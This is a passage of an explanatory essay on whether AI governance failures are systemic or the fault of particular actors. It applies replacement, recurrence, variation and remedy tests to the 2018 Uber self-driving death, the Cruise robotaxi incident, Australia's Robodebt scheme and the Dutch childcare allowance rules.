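# Why AI governance fails: systemic causes and the fault of particular actors or governments

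## Two kinds of explanation and how to tell them apart

AI governance is the laws, regulators, technical standards and company policies meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. When it fails, people who agree on the facts often disagree about the cause. In early 2018, for example, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian. One explanation is that engineers switched off an emergency brake that could have prevented the crash. Another is that competition and the threat of closure pushed a struggling unit to sacrifice safety to make its car look good beside its rivals. The first explanation suggests disciplining or retraining the engineers. The second suggests regulation and legal liability for every company that tests such cars, since new engineers would face the same pressure.

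A governance failure is a harm or serious risk that rules, oversight or an organisation's own commitments were meant to prevent but did not. The term also covers the failure to make such rules when those in charge knew they were needed. In a systemic explanation, incentives, institutional design or competition would have produced much the same failure whoever was in charge. In an actor explanation, the failure depended on the choices, competence or character of a particular person or organisation. A regime explanation is an actor explanation in which the actor is a particular government or political system.

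Causes operate at several levels: the person, the company, the industry, the state and relations between states. The same cause can be systemic at one level and an actor's fault at the next. A reckless company culture is part of the system for an engineer who joins the company, because it shapes the work of whoever takes the job, but a regulator comparing the company with its competitors would see it as a trait of one actor. Similarly, a political system is a structure to the officials inside it and a single actor to other states. Some disputes over whether a failure was "systemic" are about which level to look at, so anyone who uses the word should name the level.

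### Structure and agency

Safety researchers made a similar distinction well before the current debate about AI. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted two approaches to medical mistakes. Followers of the person approach trace accidents to forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and respond with disciplinary measures, retraining, threats of litigation and more written procedures. Followers of the system approach expect errors even in the best organisations and ask why the defences against them failed. Reason separated "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the hazard, from "latent conditions", the weaknesses that designers and managers leave behind, sometimes years earlier, such as understaffing, unworkable procedures and alarms that nobody trusts. Nearly all accidents involve both. He argued that the person approach is popular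 because blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying, legally convenient and useful to managers who want to shield the institution from blame. The approach may still be correct in a given case, but its popularity is poor evidence for that.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the corresponding argument about AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer and offers earlier places to intervene.

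Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument depends on whether the risk would fall much if one agent acted differently. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse supposes that harm would become much less likely if one malicious individual lost the motive or the access, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents supposes the same if an engineer were more patient or competent. Social scientists call this a focus on agency. People who focus on structure instead assume that in many situations the risk would stay basically the same after any one agent changed course. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. They used the railways of 1914 as an illustration. On a prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, so a technology that worked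 as intended helped to widen a war that came largely out of defensive decisions. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

The possible remedies depend on whether the pressure arises within a country or between countries. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of all companies at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw regulators' lack of resources and competence as the main obstacle to this. Between countries, there is no higher authority, so the parties often face a collective-action problem, in which each does better by not cooperating, though all would prefer that everyone cooperated.

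The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in many situations". The article illustrates structural pressure but gives no way to find out whether a given failure would still have happened with a different actor.

Other critics objected to the vocabulary. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, agreed that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, much as climate change is. But Krueger argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves developers who should have known better, and in some cases did. Calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants a catastrophe but many people will accept some risk of one for a large personal benefit, so neither word covers negligence. In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah replied that "structural" makes it even easier to excuse people. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents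 and still blame Boeing, while a "structural" problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger granted this but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful. Both have a case, because a company can be under real competitive pressure and still have had a safer option it could have taken.

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, doubted that structural risks form a category. They treated structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, Clarke went further and called the abstraction mostly unnecessary, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and nobody has said clearly what it means for a failure to be "mostly" one of them.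 This is a good objection to classifying failures by type, but the practical question remains whether a change of people or a change of incentives would have prevented a particular failure.

### Four tests

The replacement test is to ask whether another competent actor in the same position would have failed in the same way. If so, the position explains more of the failure than the actor does. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), the political scientist Greenstein recommended a similar rough criterion, "substitutability", which involves imagining how other available actors would have performed under comparable circumstances. Hospitals apply a version of the test to their staff. Investigators at EPUT, a health service trust in Essex, England, must consider whether peers with comparable experience and qualifications would have behaved in the same way. If so, action against the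 individual alone is unlikely to be appropriate.

The weakness of the replacement test is that the replacement is usually imagined, and the result depends on who is imagined. An average manager might have failed where an excellent one would not. An essay at Good Authority, a political science site, acknowledges that nobody can re-run a situation with a different leader. According to the essay, leaders are interchangeable in routine business and in extreme emergencies where only one course is open, but different leaders often decide differently in the many situations in between.

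Economists have found something close to a real replacement test. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office, reasoning that such deaths remove a leader for reasons unrelated to the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, an article about the research for general readers, 77 leaders had died in office other than by assassination, and 57 of them had adequate economic data. The economists compared growth over periods of three to seven years before and after each death. Growth changed by more than its normal fluctuations would explain, and the effects appeared strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

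That would suggest looking harder at the person wherever institutions are weak, but Easterly and Pennings pointed out in *Leader Value Added* that we can learn little about a particular leader's contribution from a finding about leaders in general. When they estimated the effect on economic growth of each national leader since 1950, leaders of non-democracies were no more likely to show a statistically significant effect than leaders of democracies. Growth is also very different from AI safety, so the method of comparison is more applicable here than the numbers.

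In the recurrence test, an investigator looks for the same failure across different actors who face the same conditions. Reason's rationale was that mishaps fall into patterns, and the same circumstances can provoke similar errors regardless of the people involved. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents one instance unusually well. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the shuttle Columbia seventeen years later. Engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets before the Challenger accident, and foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle before the Columbia accident. The design allowed for neither problem, but each time a shuttle came home safely, managers took the flight as further evidence that the damage was tolerable. NASA's administrators, the Congress and the presidency had all changed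 between the two accidents, while tight budgets and schedule pressure had persisted or returned.

Recurrence of this kind makes it unlikely that the managers of 2003 were the whole problem. It is weaker evidence that the problem extended beyond NASA, because both accidents happened there, and a culture that outlives its managers may still be peculiar to one organisation. To show that an industry is at fault, an investigator needs evidence of the same failure at separate companies and some reason to think that they did not copy one another. Even then, recurrence does not excuse anyone, because several companies can be negligent at once.

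The variation test is the reverse. If actors under the same conditions behaved differently, the difference is evidence that the cause lies with the actor. Reason described "high reliability organisations", such as nuclear aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do complex and dangerous work under time pressure with almost no catastrophic failures over several years. Hazardous conditions evidently do not make disaster inevitable. But he attributed their record to training and a shared preoccupation with what might go wrong, so the variation is evidence that the organisation matters, and tells us rather little about individual heroes. It is harder to establish that the conditions were the same. A rich company can afford a delay that would ruin a small one. A careful company may also lose customers to careless rivals and become less careful, in which case an early comparison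 would overstate the role of character. Sometimes the difference in outcomes is due to luck, because two companies took the same risk and only one was harmed by it.

The remedy test comes last, after someone has tried to fix the failure. The investigator checks whether the failure stopped when a new person took over, or only when the rules or incentives changed. Observing an actual intervention is a great advantage over imagining one. But dismissals and reforms tend to happen together, and a dismissal can itself change incentives by alarming the successor. Often only one kind of remedy is tried. The Columbia board observed that when investigators stop at a technical flaw and an individual's error, the usual response is to fix the part and "replace or retrain the individual responsible".

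Reforms meant to prevent rare disasters are also hard to judge, because even a long period without a disaster proves little. NASA made many of the organisational changes that investigators recommended after Challenger, but the Columbia accident board found that management had later undone them under government pressure to save money. For most of the seventeen years between the two accidents, an observer could have counted the reforms as a success. The board concluded that NASA could not solve its problems "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". Its evidence suggests that a reorganisation can also fail if the pressure that produced the old arrangement remains.

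### When both explanations are true

A structure can make a governance failure likely, while an actor decides whether it happens, when, and in what form. A full account would include both, just as a full account of an avalanche would include the steep slope and the skier who set it off. Explanations compete when they name different causes of the same kind, as when either of two skiers may have set off the avalanche. Jackson and Pettit's *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* questions the common assumption that a more detailed description of the mechanism is always a better explanation. A minute-by-minute history of the meeting at which a company approved an unsafe product may be accurate and still leave out the most useful fact, that a dozen other meetings could have ended the same way.

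The political theorist Dennis Thompson has described several such mixtures outside AI. One, from *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014), is the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its officials were corrupt, but the agency also had the conflicting tasks of promoting the industry and regulating it. Thompson judged that promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if its officials had been honest.

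The credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007 are a closer parallel to competing companies. Banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and an agency that withheld good ratings would soon have lost the client. This business brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. But some analysts knew that they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, and the agencies could have revised those ratings sooner. The incentive explains why all the agencies were tempted, but it does not show that their executives had no choice.

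### Cause, blame and the problem of many hands

Whether someone caused a failure and whether they deserve blame for it are separate questions. Thompson adopts the usual criteria, under which a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and did not come from compulsion or ignorance. Ignorance has degrees. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post set out a scale from law: intent, a side effect the person knew would follow, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (a chance the person could not have been expected to know about). An engineer who disables a safeguard could fall anywhere on that scale, even if the causes of the failure were the same in each case. So a systemic explanation is not enough to clear anyone of blame. The Columbia board emphasized history and budgets but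 still insisted that individuals remain accountable for their actions.

The safety researcher Dekker, in *Just culture*, is more sceptical about blame. In his view, culpability depends on the language people use to describe an incident and on who has the authority to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and is not inherent in the act. He does not set out to exonerate individuals. Different accounts of the same incident lead to different countermeasures, and Dekker asks which kind of accountability promotes justice and safety, one that looks back and seeks retribution or one that looks forward and seeks change.

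Reformers still need to know who did what. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its main findings was a "failure of imagination". Thompson objected that nobody could redesign an office based on that finding, because the report did not establish which officials had failed to share information or what else they could have done.

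Large organisations make such questions hard to answer. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Each can point to the others, and nobody seems responsible. Thompson still defended personal responsibility, based on what each official caused and willed. He rejected both holding the person at the top responsible for everything and blaming the group as a whole.

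Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise thought that writers on the subject had been too quick to find outcomes for which no individual was responsible. They distinguished a true void of responsibility from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The distinction is useful to investigators, because asking who caused an oil spill may identify nobody, while asking who skipped the usual precautions on the well may identify a few people. Even then, Thompson acknowledged, the harm can exceed what those people could reasonably answer for. To cover the remainder, he proposed appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's design and correct its defects, so that if they neglect the task, the next investigators will know whom to hold to account.

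## The 2018 Uber self-driving death: driver, company or regulator

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car recorded its behaviour in tenths of a second and filmed the employee at the wheel. Investigators could therefore establish who and what had failed far more precisely than in most AI cases, but people still disagree about which failure mattered most.

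### The crash second by second

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and does not assign blame. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

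| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary and moving along the next lane, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
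| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; one-second delay in braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and system plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not designed it to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its drivers to expect such pedestrians, and the drivers told investigators they encountered them on the road.

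The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the collision required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to give the software time to rule out a false alarm or the driver time to take over. Nothing alerted the driver when the delay began. After the delay, Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash, not to make one less severe.

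The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake was a separate system that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. With the factory brake active, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the brake would have worked. But when the British firm Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a closed course, a standard car of the same model also missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

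One of Vasquez's accounts streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she looked at the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react.

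### What the board found and whom the state prosecuted

The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It attributed three contributing failures to a poor safety culture at Uber's unit: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

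Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience of safety management. In the autumn of 2017 the unit went from two employees per car to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Arizona asked for no application or safety plan, and applied only the rules for ordinary vehicles to test cars with a person inside.

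The prosecution was much narrower. The county attorney in Phoenix passed the case to a neighbouring county because his office had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019 the prosecutor there wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in her letter and wrote it eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, so it is weak evidence of how far Uber caused the death. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website.

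By 15 September 2020 Vasquez had been charged with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation. The judge left open whether the offence was a felony or a misdemeanour. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers told the court that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone beside her. They argued that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

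Both statements can be true. The defence described a job in which somebody would eventually fail, and the prosecutor described what this employee had agreed to do. But the state convicted only the last person in the chain of causes, not the people who had designed her job or decided that she would do it alone.

### Can better management prevent such accidents?

Accident researchers have argued for decades about how to explain crashes like this one. Investigators using what James Reason called the person approach would focus on Vasquez's use of her phone, while those using his system approach would examine why nothing else stopped the car. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. Uber had removed several of its own defences, including the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking and the second employee.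 Reason thought managers could find and repair such weaknesses before anyone was hurt.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies have many hidden interactions and so little slack that one failure quickly sets off another. However well these systems are managed, small faults will sometimes combine in ways that nobody can foresee or interrupt. Extra safety devices may even increase the risk by adding complexity. Perrow recommended abandoning the most dangerous of these technologies, such as nuclear power.

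Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a pattern that the Columbia board also found at NASA, in which each safe return made known damage seem more tolerable. On her account, NASA's managers mostly followed their own rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives, so better-behaved managers would probably have made the same decision to launch. Perrow objected that she attributed the decision to culture rather than power, even though managers had overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch.

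The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she described a hierarchy in which legislators, regulators, managers and operators each set limits for the level below and need feedback on whether those limits hold. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or the feedback fails. Leveson rejects Perrow's fatalism because designers can choose simpler systems with more slack. She also thinks Reason's Swiss cheese model still encourages investigators to look for a chain of failures, even though an accident can happen when every part works as specified.

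Perrow's theory fits some of the software's behaviour. The shifting classifications, the discarded tracking history and the delay in braking together used up the available time. But crossing a city street away from a crosswalk is ordinary, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement he added to the board's report.

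Vaughan's idea fits the company better than the driver. Landsberg thought Uber had dropped the second employee partly because testing was going so well. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, which may have made looking away feel safe. But she was breaking a rule she knew, whereas Vaughan's engineers believed they were following theirs.

Leveson's model explains the most about this accident. Uber had footage of its drivers but rarely watched it. Arizona asked for no safety plans. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the board's report, when 62 held testing permits in California alone. Watching the footage would have cost Uber very little, so ordinary management could have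 prevented this accident, at least.

### Another driver, another company

The replacement test suggests fairly clearly that putting a different driver in the job would not have removed the risk. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, but this did not prevent the same violation in March 2018. There may have been many more violations, because Uber checked the footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB also cited research from aviation, air traffic control and industry showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as the automation gets better. Uber could therefore expect that one of its drivers would be looking away when they needed to intervene.

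Most drivers would not necessarily have streamed television through an entire trip. Nobody knows what share of Uber's drivers did anything similar, and bringing a distraction along is different from losing focus because of tiredness or boredom.

The argument for blaming the company is that its engineers were under pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the engineers switched off the emergency brake because of competition and the threat of closure, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Business Insider had reported a similar account, based on interviews and internal documents. Its sources said part of the motive was to give Khosrowshahi a smooth demonstration in about April 2018, known inside the unit as "Dara's ride".

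Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article nine months before the board finished its work, and the board recorded technical reasons instead. Uber had switched off the factory brake because of radar interference, and had built a delay into its own software because of false alarms. These reasons are compatible with the explanation that engineers were under pressure, since false alarms make for a jerky ride and engineers with a demonstration due in weeks have little time to fix them properly. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority. It resumed testing nine months after the crash with the factory brake switched on. The radar interference was a real problem, but Uber could have solved it earlier.

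There is also a case for blaming Eric Meyhofer, who led the unit. Business Insider reported that he kept cars on public roads despite widely known software problems because he wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures, such as miles driven. A former employee alleged that he was fired for raising safety concerns. Former employees can have grievances, but Business Insider based its account of Meyhofer on documents as well as half a dozen employees.

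Competitors in the same market made different choices. According to Fortune (2019), the General Motors subsidiary Cruise used two people in each test car. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had recognised the danger of inattention years earlier. In about 2013, Google's staff tried a system that drove on motorways under human supervision, and some stopped paying attention or even fell asleep. The company gave up on selling such a system and aimed for cars that need no human backup, though it still used safety drivers in its tests.

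The comparison is not entirely fair to Uber, because Waymo had a head start of several years and a rich parent that was not threatening to close it. However, these differences also weaken the claim that the market was responsible. Every company in the industry faced competition, but only Uber had the deadline for Dara Khosrowshahi's ride and the fear of closure, which suggests that Uber was at fault rather than the industry as a whole.

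### Arizona, California and the Cruise crash

State rules also differed. California had required permits for testing since 2014. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for one, pulled its cars from San Francisco and sent them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them. It obtained a California permit the following year. The episode suggests a systemic explanation for Arizona's light oversight, because a state that demands safety plans can lose a technology company to a neighbour that does not. Other states also had little oversight. Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when Uber was driving in Pittsburgh before the crash, and 21 states still had no rules on testing in June 2019. Arizona's conduct after the crash is harder to excuse. Its governor suspended Uber within eight days, but more than a year and a half later any other company could still test there just as Uber had.

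Stricter rules might not have saved Herzberg. California did not require a second person in the car, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules made testing safer. It also relayed the criticism that, because California requires companies to report how often their systems disengage, a company that wants better figures can set its software to stay engaged longer in risky situations.

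California's system faced a harder test on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not clearly tell regulators, and three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other senior managers. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.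 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

Cruise had been more careful than Uber in 2018, at least in how it staffed its test cars. Five years later, while expanding quickly in competition with Waymo, it hid a failure. This change supports the view that competition makes careful companies less careful. Yet Waymo was operating in the same city under the same regulators, and it kept its permits. Some of the difference was luck, because a pedestrian is rarely thrown in front of a taxi and no Waymo car had faced quite the same situation. Luck does not explain the concealment, because a company can describe even an unforeseeable crash honestly the next day.

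The legal outcomes of the two cases also differed. The Cruise taxi had nobody at the wheel, so federal prosecutors had no one in Vasquez's position to charge and pursued the company.

### Remedies and the record to 2026

Uber made the most thorough changes after the crash. It put a second employee back in each car, installed cameras that sound a warning when a driver looks away for several seconds, and created a safety department separate from the engineers developing the system. It also rewrote the software to keep an object's tracking history and allow for people crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation, the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Meyhofer stayed in charge until Uber agreed to sell the unit in December 2020, so the improvements did not depend on replacing him. How well the changes worked is uncertain, because when the NTSB reported,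 Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour.

Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Companies testing above 25 miles per hour must either use two people or give a lone driver enhanced training. The scheme is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by the time of the board's report, and officials had asked each for more information before granting a permit.

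The board recommended that the federal regulator, NHTSA, make safety assessments compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA replied in a letter (NHTSA, 2020), but the assessments remained voluntary in the following years. From June 2021 it required companies to report crashes, which gave it some of the feedback it had lacked in 2018.

By 2026 the federal government was loosening rules about how cars are built while drafting new ones about how they behave. In June the transportation department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed only for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In July, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox obtained the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. The exemption came with a promise that safety regulations would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances", according to *The Trump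 administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

The same month, the administration was responding to a series of mishaps by preparing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The department also urged developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances, Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported. Eight years after Herzberg's death, the country still had no federal standard for how well a self-driving system must drive.

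Companies still respond differently to the rules that do exist. Zoox applied for an exemption before it began charging passengers. In September 2026 NHTSA was investigating Tesla over its deployment of the Cybercab, a driverless taxi, in Austin, Texas. Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reported that Tesla had refused to take part in the exemption process. If investigators confirm this, it will be hard to blame the rules alone, since Zoox had just shown that a company could comply with them.

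## Welfare algorithms in Australia and the Netherlands

Commercial competition cannot explain the failures of welfare agencies, because they have no rivals to overtake. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia and the Netherlands demanded money from large numbers of people who did not owe it, and continued for years after lawyers and officials had objected. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was simple automation, and anyone could do its central calculation on a pocket calculator. The Dutch tax authority relied mainly on harsh rules and staff checks, but it also used a self-learning risk model to choose which claims to examine.

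### How Robodebt created debts

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, took each person's annual earnings from tax office records, divided them by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software classed the difference as under-reported income. People then had to prove otherwise, sometimes for work they had done as far back as 2010, or receive a demand for repayment.

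Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of A$500 and truthfully reports no earnings. The software spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced her payment by A$450. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

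Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people on benefits do not. According to Mortgage Business, a trade publication, the Australian government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it stopped the practice. It agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation.

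### The warnings and the Royal Commission

A newly elected government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that people in the government had known about the scheme's legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a brief stating that the plan would need a change in the law and projecting 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. When the proposal reached the cabinet's budget committee a few weeks later, it mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

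Another chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when press criticism led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, to examine it. The Department of Social Services sent the Ombudsman its 2014 advice and new advice that supported the scheme. The Ombudsman concluded that April that the scheme was lawful. Holmes found that the new advice was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. Numerous tribunal rulings against averaging did not stop the scheme either, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The controls that Nancy Leveson's model calls for existed, but officials gave false information to some of the people operating them and ignored others.

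Holmes criticised individuals severely. Her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, and that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by releasing personal information about welfare recipients to the media. A third minister, Stuart Robert, had defended the debts' accuracy with statistics "which he knew could not be right", the Goulburn Post reported. Robert replied that he was the minister who had worked to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

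### What happened to the people she named

Holmes put some of her findings in a sealed chapter and referred people to other authorities for investigation. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, finished its inquiries in September 2024 and found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only two, the former department heads Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Officials who still worked for the government received penalties such as fines and demotions, and none lost their job. Leon rejected the findings against her and argued that she had acted as quickly as she could to end a scheme the government was strongly committed to.

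The other inquiry began with a referral from Holmes, who sent six names to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission decided in 2024 to take no action. Its inspector then found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer reopened the matter. After private hearings with 39 witnesses, the commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) named two officials as corrupt. Mark Withnell, of Human Services, had told colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging, though he knew that averaging would be central to it. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corruption. They did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made in the hearings could not be used in a criminal court.

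The anti-corruption investigators' reasoning about Morrison resembles the replacement test. His scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from a single portfolio, and the official checklist did not say that the law had to change. The investigators thought that any minister working at that pace would have relied on the paperwork. That fairly describes a busy minister, but a particularly careful one might have remembered signing a contrary warning less than five weeks earlier. The investigators were also asking a narrower question than Holmes, which was whether his conduct was corrupt. They agreed with many of her criticisms of "serious maladministration".

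The inquiry explained Withnell's corrupt conduct as largely systemic and Wilson's as her own fault, although both officials were involved in the same scheme. For Withnell, it blamed mainly his surroundings: a branch that knew almost nothing about social security law, lawyers whom staff had not properly involved, an unrealistic timetable and a senior colleague who pressed for delivery. For Wilson, almost everything it listed was her own failure to check, to follow up or to tell the truth.

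The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent, independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme, at least until parliament changed the law. This is a good argument for making such advice compulsory, because the rule would apply no matter who held the posts. But a lawyer can only assess a proposal as officials describe it, and Withnell had described his proposal falsely.

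### How the Dutch childcare rules worked

Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has paid working parents a childcare allowance in advance and settled the exact amount later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. From 2009, if parents had not paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Later it did the same over administrative errors such as a missing signature. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €200 of her own share unpaid could owe the full €10,000, although the childcare centre already had the money. Because poorer families received larger allowances, they also faced larger demands.

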